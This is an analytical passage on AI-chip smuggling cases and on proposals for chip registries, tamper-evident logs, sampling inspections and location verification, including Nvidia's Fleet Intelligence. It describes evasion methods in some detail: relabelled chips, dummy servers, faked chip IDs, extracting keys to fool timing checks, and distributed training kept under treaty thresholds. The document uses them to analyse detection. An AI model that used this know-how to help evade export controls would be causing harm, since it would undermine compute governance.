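In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says they arranged for an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. It says false records named Company-1 as the end user, and a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked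 boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth about $510 million allegedly went to China this way in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

Prosecutors allege that in August 2025 the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases, to deceive Super Micro's own auditors. They say some of the same replicas were later used for a Commerce Department inspection, and that surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing for it by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

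*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. According to KION's report on the indictment, one auditor was off-site being entertained at Company-1's expense while Sun took photos and videos of the dummy servers for the audit.

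Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant.

A separate case in Taiwan suggests that more than one group used this method. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged nine people in August, including an Nvidia manager who allegedly authorised the release of the chips. *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026) reports that forged documents listed 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips as placed in data centres in Taiwan. In fact, 74 reached China, most through Indonesia, and Taiwanese customs officers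 stopped the other 56 after noticing something odd. Any order of more than eight such servers was supposed to involve a visit to the customer.

### Dies that ended up with Huawei

The evidence about TSMC's dies comes from a laboratory, company statements and trade restrictions, so it shows less about who wrote what. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator. US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Sophgo on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. Outside researchers have estimated that two to three million dies reached Huawei.

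TSMC's own records of these dies may have been accurate down to the position on the wafer, but if the allegation is right, the customer misstated whom they were for. To cover this case, a chip registry would also have to start before the sale of finished accelerators, because TSMC delivered dies. Shavit's proposal to start tracking at the factory would have covered them, but would have listed Sophgo as the holder.

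### Which of the false records a log would have exposed

The table lists the main records that were false or missing, though most of these claims are still allegations. It assumes that each record, including the shipping papers, would have gone into an append-only log that everyone concerned could read.

| Case | Record | Who made it, and when | What was wrong | Would the log alone have shown it? |
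|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | Export filings for "adapter group" | A New York shipping company, March to May 2025 | False when made | No |
| Adapters | Serial numbers and barcodes on new labels | Workers whom Gong allegedly hired, April and May 2025 | Identifier swapped | No |
| Adapters | Shipping papers for the 85 chips | Whoever arranged the shipment, 3 to 6 June 2025 | Altered later | Yes |
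| Adapters | Contracts and invoices for a cover buyer | Discussed on 6 and 7 June 2025, for orders placed from March to May | Added later | Yes, if anyone had entered them |
| Dummy servers | Statements that Company-1 was the end user | The defendants and Company-1's executives, 2024 and 2025 | False when made | No |
| Dummy servers | Leases for data-centre space | Chang allegedly helped, in connection with the audits | False when made | No |
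| Dummy servers | Company-1's shipments to China | Nobody | Never entered | No |
| Dummy servers | Serial number stickers on the dummies | Sun and a broker, before the December 2025 inspection | Identifier swapped | No |
| Huawei | The account of whom the dies were for | TSMC's customer, before October 2024 | False when made | No |
| Huawei | The transfer of the dies to Huawei | Nobody | Never entered | No |

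The log would have helped with two of the ten, both attempts to change a story after agents had turned up. If someone had replaced the German buyer with the Taiwanese one in a log, the log would have kept both versions in order. A March purchase first logged in June would appear among the June entries, after tree heads that witnesses had signed in April and May. Yuan's alleged objection about the dates suggests that even ordinary paperwork makes this kind of forgery awkward. A log would make it futile if the registry also had a reporting deadline, such as the seven days that *OHGOOD* suggests, because a late entry would then break a rule.

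The smugglers got chips out of the country by lying at the outset or keeping quiet afterwards. None of them needed to alter an old record, so a log's guarantee of integrity would not have stopped them. In the toy log, an unreported resale would leave the root at 644, just as the off-the-books sale of chip A-021 did.

The usual remedy for entries that are false when made is to require the buyer's signature. This would have helped somewhat against the adapter network. In the New Jersey warehouse, agents found an invoice for 100 H200 chips that listed an Australian company as the purchaser and Australia as the destination. If that company had known nothing about the order, it would not have signed. The network also could not have waited until June to recruit a cover buyer, because the buyer would have had to sign in the spring. But Company-1's executives allegedly helped to write the false end-user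 records, so they would have signed them too, and the owner of a shell company can sign on its behalf. The registry would have to check that a buyer is a real business before accepting its signature.

Unreported transfers show up only when somebody compares the log with records that the smuggler does not control. Matching each dispatch with a receipt, as the IAEA does for nuclear material, would have found nothing wrong with Super Micro's deliveries, since Company-1 did receive the servers. The discrepancy was between the servers Company-1 should still have had and the number it could have been running. At roughly $300,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion buys about 8,000 servers, which would draw some 80 megawatts at 10 kilowatts each. Super Micro's compliance staff seem to have suspected a similar discrepancy, since the conspirators thought they needed to show leases. An electricity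 company's record of having supplied 80 megawatts would be much harder to forge than a lease.

In the Huawei case, the useful second record would have come from whoever packaged the dies. A January 2025 US rule takes a step toward this by requiring foundries to presume that advanced dies are restricted unless an approved designer or packaging company is involved.

Detecting swapped identifiers requires a physical check of the number in the silicon, because the Sandkyan labels and the stickers on the dummy servers would both have passed a scan of the box. In the adapter case, the registry would still have listed the Houston company as the holder of its Nvidia chips, and an inspector who asked to see them would have found them gone. A customs officer at the airport would have had less information, because a box of "adapters" has no chip number on it to look up.

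A company barred from buying chips can also rent them from an owner who has registered them truthfully and never moved them. None of the three cases involved this, and a log would not catch it. Location checks would not catch it either, since the chips are where they should be. As of August 2026, American lawmakers were considering a Remote Access Security Act that would extend export controls to such use through the cloud, according to 何. Enforcing it would mean checking customers and payments.

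### How many chips an inspector has to check

Physical checks are expensive, but inspectors don't have to look at every chip. Suppose a fraction *p* of the chips on a holder's list is missing, and inspectors choose *n* of the listed chips at random. The chance that all the chosen chips are there is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this to reach 95 per cent, *n* has to be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, that is 2.996 ÷ 0.0513 = 58.4, so 59 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding a missing chip.

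| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Chance that 59 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6% |

The formula doesn't include fleet size, so 59 checks work as well for a million chips as for 20,000. Small fleets need slightly fewer, such as 51 when 10 of 200 chips are missing. But a small share of a large fleet can be a lot of chips. Baker's lower figure for a serious violation of an AI agreement was 10,000 chips. In a country with a million chips, that is 1 per cent, so inspectors would need 299 checks, which is still a modest number for a national inspectorate.

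In the Taiwanese case, the paperwork listed 130 servers as being in Taiwan, but 74 of them went to China. Even if the other 56 had been properly installed, an inspector who asked to see four servers chosen at random from the list would have had a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

The calculation's most important assumption is that an inspector can recognise a missing chip, and the smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly broke it. If a dummy fools the inspector four times out of five, a fleet with 5 per cent missing behaves like one with 1 per cent missing, and the number of checks needed rises from 59 to 299. An auditor who accepts photographs will probably never recognise a dummy, and then no number of checks is enough. If the indictment is right, thousands of the servers in the warehouses were fake, and Super Micro's auditors would have learned more by opening a handful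 and switching them on than by counting all the boxes.

The inspectors must also choose the sample themselves, from the full list, and the holder must not have time to react. An append-only log helps with this. If the inspectors record the tree head before drawing the sample, the holder can't delete the missing chips from the list overnight, and a sudden sale of 500 chips to a friendly company would appear in the log after the draw. A chip that never entered the log can't be drawn, so sampling tests the entries but not whether every chip was logged at the factory.

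The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. Smugglers tend to take whole servers, so checking 59 chips in eight servers is closer to making eight checks. If 5 per cent of the servers are gone, eight checks find a gap only about a third of the time. Inspectors should spread the sample over as many servers as they can.

A gap also doesn't prove smuggling. If an honest operator had discarded 0.5 per cent of its chips as broken without reporting it, 59 checks would find a gap about one time in four, and 299 checks more than three times in four. Holders would have to record broken chips promptly, or inspectors would spend most of their time investigating discarded ones.

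### What a fixed false statement is worth in court

These cases arguably understate the log's value. A false entry that nobody can alter, signed by a known person on a known date, is evidence against that person. American law already treats export records this way. As O'Neill's complaint sets out, exporters must file accurate details for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a licence. Knowingly filing false details is a federal crime. Hsu's charges covered unlawful export information as well as smuggling, according to KEDT (2025). A registry could create the same kind of offence for chip transfers. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the entry was false and that the signer knew it, without tracing the chip to a data centre in China, where witnesses are unlikely to help them.

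A signed log entry also commits a dishonest buyer to details that can be checked. Company-1 allegedly told Super Micro that it was the end user, a claim too vague to disprove easily. If it had been required to sign an entry for each server giving the chip identifiers and location, finding even one of those chips elsewhere would have contradicted a specific statement by a particular executive. Each new purchase would have required more such statements, consistent with the earlier ones.

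The risk from insiders is probably the best reason to keep the record outside the company. Liaw sat on Super Micro's board when he allegedly helped to get the compliance holds lifted, and the Nvidia manager in Taiwan allegedly had the authority to release the chips. Someone with that much power might also be able to alter the files afterwards, although nobody has alleged that either man did. If every hold and release had gone into a log with outside witnesses, investigators could rely on the sequence even if the company's own copy were altered or lost.

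A log helps less where a government already holds the record. The adapter filings were in a customs database that the smugglers could not secretly rewrite, and agents found them easily once they knew which company to look up. They had no reason to look until the informant gave them one. The most striking evidence in the Super Micro case came from surveillance cameras and encrypted chat messages.

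Signatures also help only if a court can reach the signer. The company named in the adapter filings had no bank account or business activity that agents could find, and Chang had not been arrested when prosecutors announced the charges. A registry could reduce this problem by accepting signatures only from named officers of firms with a verified address, in countries that would prosecute or extradite them. Smugglers would then have to hire people willing to risk prison under their own names, which would cost more than renting a desk in Colorado. Some people would still take that risk, as Hsu did for a share of a $160 million trade.

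Even with a log, punishment would come late. Prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges about ten months after $510 million of servers had allegedly gone to China.

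## Proposals for registries of AI chips

Most plans for a chip registry are designed to catch people who lie about their chips or move them without telling anyone, as in the smuggling cases. They are much less detailed about cheating by the registry's keeper.

### From a directory to a draft treaty

Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* described a registry as one part of an inspection system meant to let governments check that nobody had trained a model in breach of an agreed rule. Inspectors would take a random sample of a company's chips and examine records of what each had computed. The sample means little unless the inspectors know which chips the company owns, so a consortium of governments would keep a directory of owners. Owners would report resales and damage, and the same samples would show whether the directory was accurate. If one owner reported a large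 loss of chips, the consortium could investigate.

Shavit's paper requires a chip directory that all sides trust, but doesn't use hashes for it. The paper does use hashes elsewhere, for instance to let a company commit to an account of a training run without revealing it.

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed that the US export-control agency, BIS, run the registry. BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. Exporters would supply the data as a condition of their licences, and owners would report any chip they resold, lost or destroyed. Every two weeks BIS would select chips at random by their identifiers. The owners would have to post them to an American trade office in their region, at such short notice that a chip in China could not arrive in time. Staff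 would read each chip's identifier, check for tampering and return the chip within a day or two.

By the sampling formula, 229 inspections give a 90 per cent chance of detecting that 10,000 chips are missing from a million. Repeating this every six months means checking about one chip in 2,000 each year. CNAS put the cost at about $11 million a year, nearly all of it fixed, so ten times as many inspections would add only $0.9 million. Posting chips in for inspection also has an advantage over site visits, because staff would discover a dummy with a convincing sticker when they plugged it in.

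Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips would reach China in 2023. Their update, CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did in 2024. If that estimate is right, and exporters had registered the chips, the scheme would probably have revealed missing chips within months.

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues extended the idea to an international registry. Producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a ledger, which auditors would use to establish who was liable when chips were diverted. Sastry and colleagues left open who would keep the ledger, but they asked how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse the information in it. An official might also rewrite an entry.

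Two further proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to build superhuman AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that data-centre operators register their chips and locations with a central regulator, and that inspectors check random samples. They prefer tracking chips to looking for data centres, because few of the world's tens of thousands of data centres hold AI chips. They rate such a registry as highly feasible within a year. However, they also assume that the most likely cheats are well-resourced governments, which could undermine a single regulator's database by putting pressure on the regulator or breaking into its computers.

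*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Within 120 days, each member would send a Coalition Technical Body a register of its chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, and serial numbers where available. Members would update it at least every 90 days. Each move of AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until the body certified their destruction, so a member could not account for missing chips by saying they had failed.

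The United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body and would continue their own intelligence work. Neither the veto nor the intelligence work would settle a dispute about what a register contained at an earlier date. If each government published a hash of its register on the day of submission, anyone with a copy could settle the dispute in seconds by checking the copy against the hash.

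| Proposal | Keeper | Who reports | How others check | Tamper evidence or several operators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* | A consortium of governments | Holders along the supply chain, then owners | Random samples, monitoring of factories | Neither |
| CNAS, 2023 | The US export-control agency | Exporters, then owners | Owners post in chips drawn at random | Neither |
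| Sastry and colleagues | Left open | Producers, sellers, resellers | Audits of the ledger | Neither |
| Scher and Thiergart | A central regulator | Data-centre operators | Inspection of random samples | Neither |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | One central database | Registration starts with the manufacturer | Customs checks, audits of data centres | "Tamper-resistant", but one keeper |
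| Scher and colleagues | A technical body under the US and China | Governments | Inspectors, approval of each move | Neither |

Ansari's *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a blockchain-based registry. A blockchain with one keeper would add little, because the keeper could rewrite it from any point and nobody else would have a copy to compare it with.

These proposals probably use a single keeper because they treat the chips' owners as the adversary. That assumption is reasonable for American export controls, since BIS wants an accurate record for its own use, but it is a poor one for a treaty between rivals, each of which may suspect that someone at the registry favors the other. None of these plans addresses which countries should run the logs under such a treaty.

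### The number in the silicon

nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, starts from the keeper instead. The worry is an insider at the foundry who alters the production database to help smugglers. The remedy relies on the electronic chip ID, the burned-in number that gives a chip's lot, wafer and position.

An inspector reads the number through a test port with four or five pins. One pin carries data in, another carries data out, and the rest control timing and mode. Engineers use the port to test boards, and a 2013 revision of its industry standard, IEEE 1149.1, defines the chip ID. It is not public whether TSMC follows that standard or has its own numbering, but nacicankaya would be surprised if it did neither.

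To change one valid number into another, a forger would have to strip off the packaging with acid, cut and rejoin circuits with a focused beam of ions, and package the chip again. A laboratory could look for disturbed bonds or mismatched materials. It might also find traces of the acid, although nacicankaya found no published work that demonstrates this. Ansari thinks a state could edit a few chips this way but not plausibly thousands, and that a mismatch with the registry might still expose the edited chips.

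A cheaper way to deceive inspectors is to fake a chip's ID. The ID isn't secret, so a small circuit wired to the same pins could report one copied from a real chip. Inspectors would notice the copy only if they also read the original, which may be in a hidden data centre, so they should also give the chip a task that a dummy can't do, such as a large timed calculation. Sastry and colleagues mention physically unclonable functions, which use tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint, but Ansari notes that these need more research.

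### A new root with every batch

Under nacicankaya's plan, TSMC would publish a root with each batch and show the IDs only to authorised inspectors.

In the example below, TSMC lists only the chips that passed their tests. A toy rule fingerprints each ID by multiplying the lot number by 31, the wafer number by 57 and the position by 73, adding the results and keeping the last three digits. The example combines pairs of fingerprints as the toy log does, by adding 3 times the left number to 7 times the right.

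| Batch | Lot | Wafer | Position | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 42 | 7 | 12 | 577 |
| January | 42 | 7 | 13 | 650 |
| January | 42 | 7 | 15 | 796 |
| January | 42 | 7 | 16 | 869 |
| February | 43 | 9 | 4 | 138 |
| February | 43 | 9 | 5 | 211 |
| February | 43 | 9 | 6 | 284 |
| February | 43 | 9 | 7 | 357 |

The January pairs give 281 and 471, which combine to give a root of 140. TSMC publishes that root. The February batch on its own gives 130. TSMC adds the batch to the tree and publishes the new root, 330. If it also publishes 130, anyone who recorded the January root can calculate 3 × 140 + 7 × 130 = 1,330, check that the last three digits match the new root, and confirm that the new list extends the old one.

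Suppose smugglers have the chip from position 15, and an insider wants the record to show that it never existed. The chip at position 14 failed its test and went to scrap. The insider swaps the two in the list, so the list still has the right number of chips. The fingerprint 796 becomes 723, the January root becomes 607, and the list no longer matches the published root, 140.

A tree head normally includes the number of entries in the log, which would reveal TSMC's output. nacicankaya would keep the size of each batch secret, so TSMC would have to publish each root without this count. The number of hashes in an inclusion proof also gives a rough indication of the batch's size, which TSMC could hide by adding dummy entries, as some messaging logs do.

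The list shows a registry how many chips there are to find, but not where they went. If TSMC had listed ten million AI chips and owners had declared 9.2 million of them, inspectors would know which 800,000 were missing and could ask TSMC's customers who the buyers were. At present, anyone doing this subtraction has to estimate the total. nacicankaya also points to a 2019 design by Zhang and Guin in which each company signs the chip's ID when it passes the chip on, which would link the production list to the record of transfers.

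### Why the date matters

Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement in 2029 and later disagree about chips made in 2025. If TSMC publishes its first root during the dispute, Beijing can claim that Washington made the company leave out American chips, and Washington can suspect that an insider working for Beijing altered the list. Both suspicions would be hard to disprove. If TSMC had published a root in 2026, anyone disputing the list would have to argue that somebody falsified it three years before there was a treaty to violate, although the root would not prove that the list was accurate.

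Any falsification of an entry must therefore have happened before the root covering it was published. This is also a reason to publish roots often. An insider can still change an entry undetected between the day the factory records a chip and the day the next root appears, so monthly roots leave up to a month for tampering and daily roots up to a day. TSMC would need to publish each root where everyone would see the same version and nobody could later replace it, such as in a newspaper notice or a stock-exchange filing.

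### Neighbours that anyone could guess

Publishing a root reveals almost nothing, because an outsider would have to guess the whole list to test it against the root. A proof about a single chip reveals more. Suppose a customs officer asks whether TSMC made the chip from lot 42, wafer 7, position 12. The proof consists of the hashes 650 and 471. The officer combines the chip's hash, 577, with 650 to get 281, then combines 281 with 471 to get 140, which matches the published root.

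A competitor who gets hold of the proof can learn more by guessing chip IDs, because the IDs follow a pattern. The competitor first tries position 13, and its fingerprint matches the 650 in the proof. The number 471 covers the next two chips on the list. Positions 14 and 15 would give 741, and 14 and 16 would give 252, but 15 and 16 give 471, so the chip at position 14 must have failed its test. Finding failed chips this way helps reveal the yield, the share of chips that pass, which foundries guard closely.

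Real hashes would not prevent this, because there are few enough IDs to try them all. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI chips and a lot usually has 25 wafers, so a lot has about 1,500 possible IDs. Even if the lot code were six random letters and digits, there would be only about 3.3 trillion IDs. A good graphics card can compute ten billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in under six minutes. The hashes higher up in a proof cover more chips, but not enough to prevent guessing. If one covers 16 working chips spread over 24 positions, there are only 735,471 possible patterns, so someone could work out the test results for a good part of a wafer from a single proof.

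To prevent this, TSMC should mix a secret random number into each entry, as the messaging-key logs do. nacicankaya's post does not mention this step. Without it, the promise that the scheme reveals nothing sensitive fails once TSMC hands out its first proof. With the toy rule and the random numbers 316, 904, 131 and 585, the four January entries become 943, 278, 305 and 702, and the root becomes 128. The officer now receives 316, the random number for the chip in question, along with the hashes 278 and 829. The competitor can still compute 650 for position 13 but cannot connect it with 278 without knowing 904.

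The random numbers for ten million chips would take up 320 megabytes at 32 bytes each. TSMC should keep a sealed copy outside the company, because an insider who could not alter the list might try to destroy the numbers instead.

### Chips that were never on the list

A commitment proves only what TSMC recorded, which might be fewer chips than it made. But other companies' records would then have to be wrong too. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which two or three companies dominate, and Scher and colleagues would monitor memory makers, foundries and packaging plants together. Sastry and colleagues suggest looking for unexplained purchases of chipmaking materials. If inspectors found even one genuine TSMC chip whose ID was not on the list, that would prove the list was incomplete, because the published root would prevent TSMC from adding the ID afterwards and claiming it had been there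 all along.

A foundry could still cheat by burning the ID of a listed chip into a hidden one. Inspectors would have to read both chips to detect the duplicate, so they would still need to count chips at the factory.

### Chips sold before the registry opens

Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might not be able to find many of them. A year later Scher and Thiergart put the number in the millions and knew of nobody who had tracked the chips centrally. Inspectors relying on a registry therefore cannot rule out a training run small enough to fit on the untracked chips.

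The old chips could be identified from TSMC's archive if it goes back far enough, but governments would still have to find them. Scher and colleagues propose that governments require owners to report their chips, then use sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians, and police powers against anyone who did not comply. They think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect difficulty below 100. They also consider giving owners ten days to declare the largest sites and another 30 to declare those above 10,000 chips, but this would give the owners of smaller sites more time to hide them.

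### Old chips that still work

The untracked chips may keep working for years. CNAS estimated that about 5 per cent of Nvidia's A100 chips fail each year in heavy use, which would leave more than three-quarters working after five years. The estimate is rough. On one older supercomputer, the graphics chips had hardware failures at a rate of about 28 per cent a year, which would leave only a fifth working after five years.

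Age does not make a chip harmless. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes a hypothetical developer who wants to break the limits in the draft treaty. The developer spreads the chips over many sites, each with at most 16 H100-equivalents, too few for the treaty's register, and links the sites by ordinary 100-megabit internet connections. Each site, or group of sites, trains its own copy of the model, and the copies occasionally exchange compressed corrections. The paper uses a simulator based on published experiments to estimate the cheapest way to pass three legal or proposed thresholds within two years.

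| Threshold, in training operations | Where it comes from | Sites | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The smallest of these results is the most believable. The largest published run of this kind used about 5 × 10²³ operations, so the last row extrapolates by a factor of around 200. The run in that row would also be wasteful, since an efficient run could produce a model about as good with a fifth of the computing. Still, $1.6 million is not much for a company or a criminal group, let alone a government.

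The simulator selected the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, for several of the runs it modelled. Fifty A100s count as just under 16 H100s in computing power but have three times the memory, so each site can hold a larger model. The study therefore recommends that the treaty also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. By its estimate, this would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and add about half to the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

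A register of clusters misses all of these sites. A register of individual chips should not, because training over slow connections wastes computing power. An evader would therefore need more chips in total, and would find it harder to collect them unnoticed. Scher and colleagues considered registering every sale but decided against it because they expected few chips to remain outside the large clusters. The simulator's results suggest that they should reconsider, at least for data-centre chips. An evader could still push a training run over a limit without the regulator's knowledge by adding old, unregistered chips to registered ones.

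### Makers outside the scheme

TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues, but its list would not cover Huawei chips made in Chinese factories. The distributed-training study includes sites with 49 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, just under the treaty's threshold. If China joined an agreement, its foundries could publish roots on the same terms as TSMC. The draft treaty would halt AI chip production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. American export controls alone could not force a Chinese foundry to publish roots.

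A registry depends on chipmakers being few, and Ansari warns that this may not last, since China is investing heavily in its own factories. Ansari grades 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how soon they could work. Analysis of customs data is ready now, and chip registries come next because they need engineering but no new research. The devices a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, would take between 18 months and four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use. By then, more of the world's AI chips may come from factories that have not agreed to record them.

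## Location checks and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

A registry records where a chip's owner claims it is. An inspector can check that claim on site, and an internet server can partly check it remotely by timing the chip's reply to a message. The timing method could work on many of the chips that owners already have, while the meters a treaty might call for would take years to design and build into new chips.

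### What a fast reply proves

The check begins when a landmark, a server at a known location, sends the chip a previously unused random number called a challenge. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the signature, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number stops the owner from preparing a reply in advance.

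Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal travels faster. In a round trip of 10 milliseconds, a signal can go at most 3,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the landmark. If the signal travels only through glass fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of its full speed, the limit falls to about 1,000 km. Checkers should use the larger figure if they expect a determined opponent, who could send part of the signal by microwave radio, as some high-speed traders do.

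| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be at the speed of light | Farthest through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ms | 30 km | 20 km |
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 38 ms | 5,700 km | 3,800 km |

Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. These delays loosen the limit without making it wrong. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. According to TechSpot, Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS registry proposal, expects it to identify the country a chip is in.

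Whether that is good enough depends on where the chip is. The Chinese coast is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China. Taipei is less than 200 km from the mainland, so a chip there would have to reply in about 1 millisecond to rule out the mainland, which leaves little room for network delays.

Timing can show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away, because anyone can slow a reply down. If a chip takes 38 milliseconds to answer the landmark in Singapore, it may be in Shenzhen, or it may be nearby on a slow connection. Adding a landmark in Hong Kong would not reliably show which, since the owner of a smuggled chip could have it wait before answering. The rule therefore has to require the owner to show that the chip is close to its approved site, and it has to count a slow reply as a failure.

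Placing a relay near the landmark doesn't help a smuggler, because the relay still has to forward the challenge to the distant chip and wait for the signature. A smuggler could defeat the check by extracting the chip's private key and installing it in a device near the landmark. That is probably too hard for most smugglers but not for a state laboratory.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips in customers' data centres. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent, which Nvidia describes as read-only, collects data on power use, temperature, workload, memory errors and the links between chips, and streams it to a service in Nvidia's cloud. The agent's code is public, so customers can check what it sends. A dashboard shows customers their chips, grouped by site.

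The tool also performs attestation, a check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The agent requests measurements of the chip's current state, and the chip signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values Nvidia generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer requests it.

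Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of data-centre chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, though Fleet Intelligence can also monitor the older Hopper generation. The H100s and H200s that smugglers relabelled as adapters were Hopper chips, and the B300s in the Taiwanese case are Blackwell chips.

A pass does not show where a chip is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server data and communication delays, but Nvidia does not explain the method in its technical introduction. The method's reliability depends on whether the chip itself signs the reply that Nvidia times. If the agent answers instead, an owner could run the agent on a cheap server in Singapore and pass along signed measurements from chips in Shenzhen, and a half-second delay in each measurement would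 not affect the result.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customer sites after delivery.

The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no total for comparison, but Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock suggests the tool covered a few per cent of it at most. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply, which chips the rule covers or what happens to a firm that refuses.

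If Nvidia enforces the requirement by refusing to sell, it becomes the relying party, as browsers are for certificates. There are signs that this would work. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if that helped it get approval for chips. Under BIS's November rules, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

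The requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. The straw buyers in the adapter case claimed to be ordering partly for American customers, so the requirement would not have applied to those orders.

### Who could check Nvidia's records

Nvidia holds the Fleet Intelligence records, runs the attestation service, issues the certificates behind the chips' signatures and generates the reference values. Customers can download reports about their own chips, and *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records feed BIS audits. A customer or BIS could therefore compare old and new reports for changes, but only in data it had already received. Nvidia describes no way for an outsider to check whether someone at the company has changed a stored result.

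Nvidia has a commercial interest in what the records show, since evidence of diversion could cost it sales. If a future inquiry asked whether Nvidia had edited the records, the company could offer only its own assurances.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon turn tracking into a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, explained, it would have required a location verification mechanism on every export-controlled advanced chip. The sponsors soon widened the choice. In a July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), three kinds of mechanism would qualify, along with any other that the Commerce Department found good enough:

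- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic certification by an American company, or its subsidiary, that all its chips are accounted for, if Commerce finds that it has continuous and secure control of them;
- location signals, in which a trusted landmark times the chip's replies.

The draft gave Commerce a year to impose the requirement, instead of the original 180 days. It did not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any location hardware in the chip.

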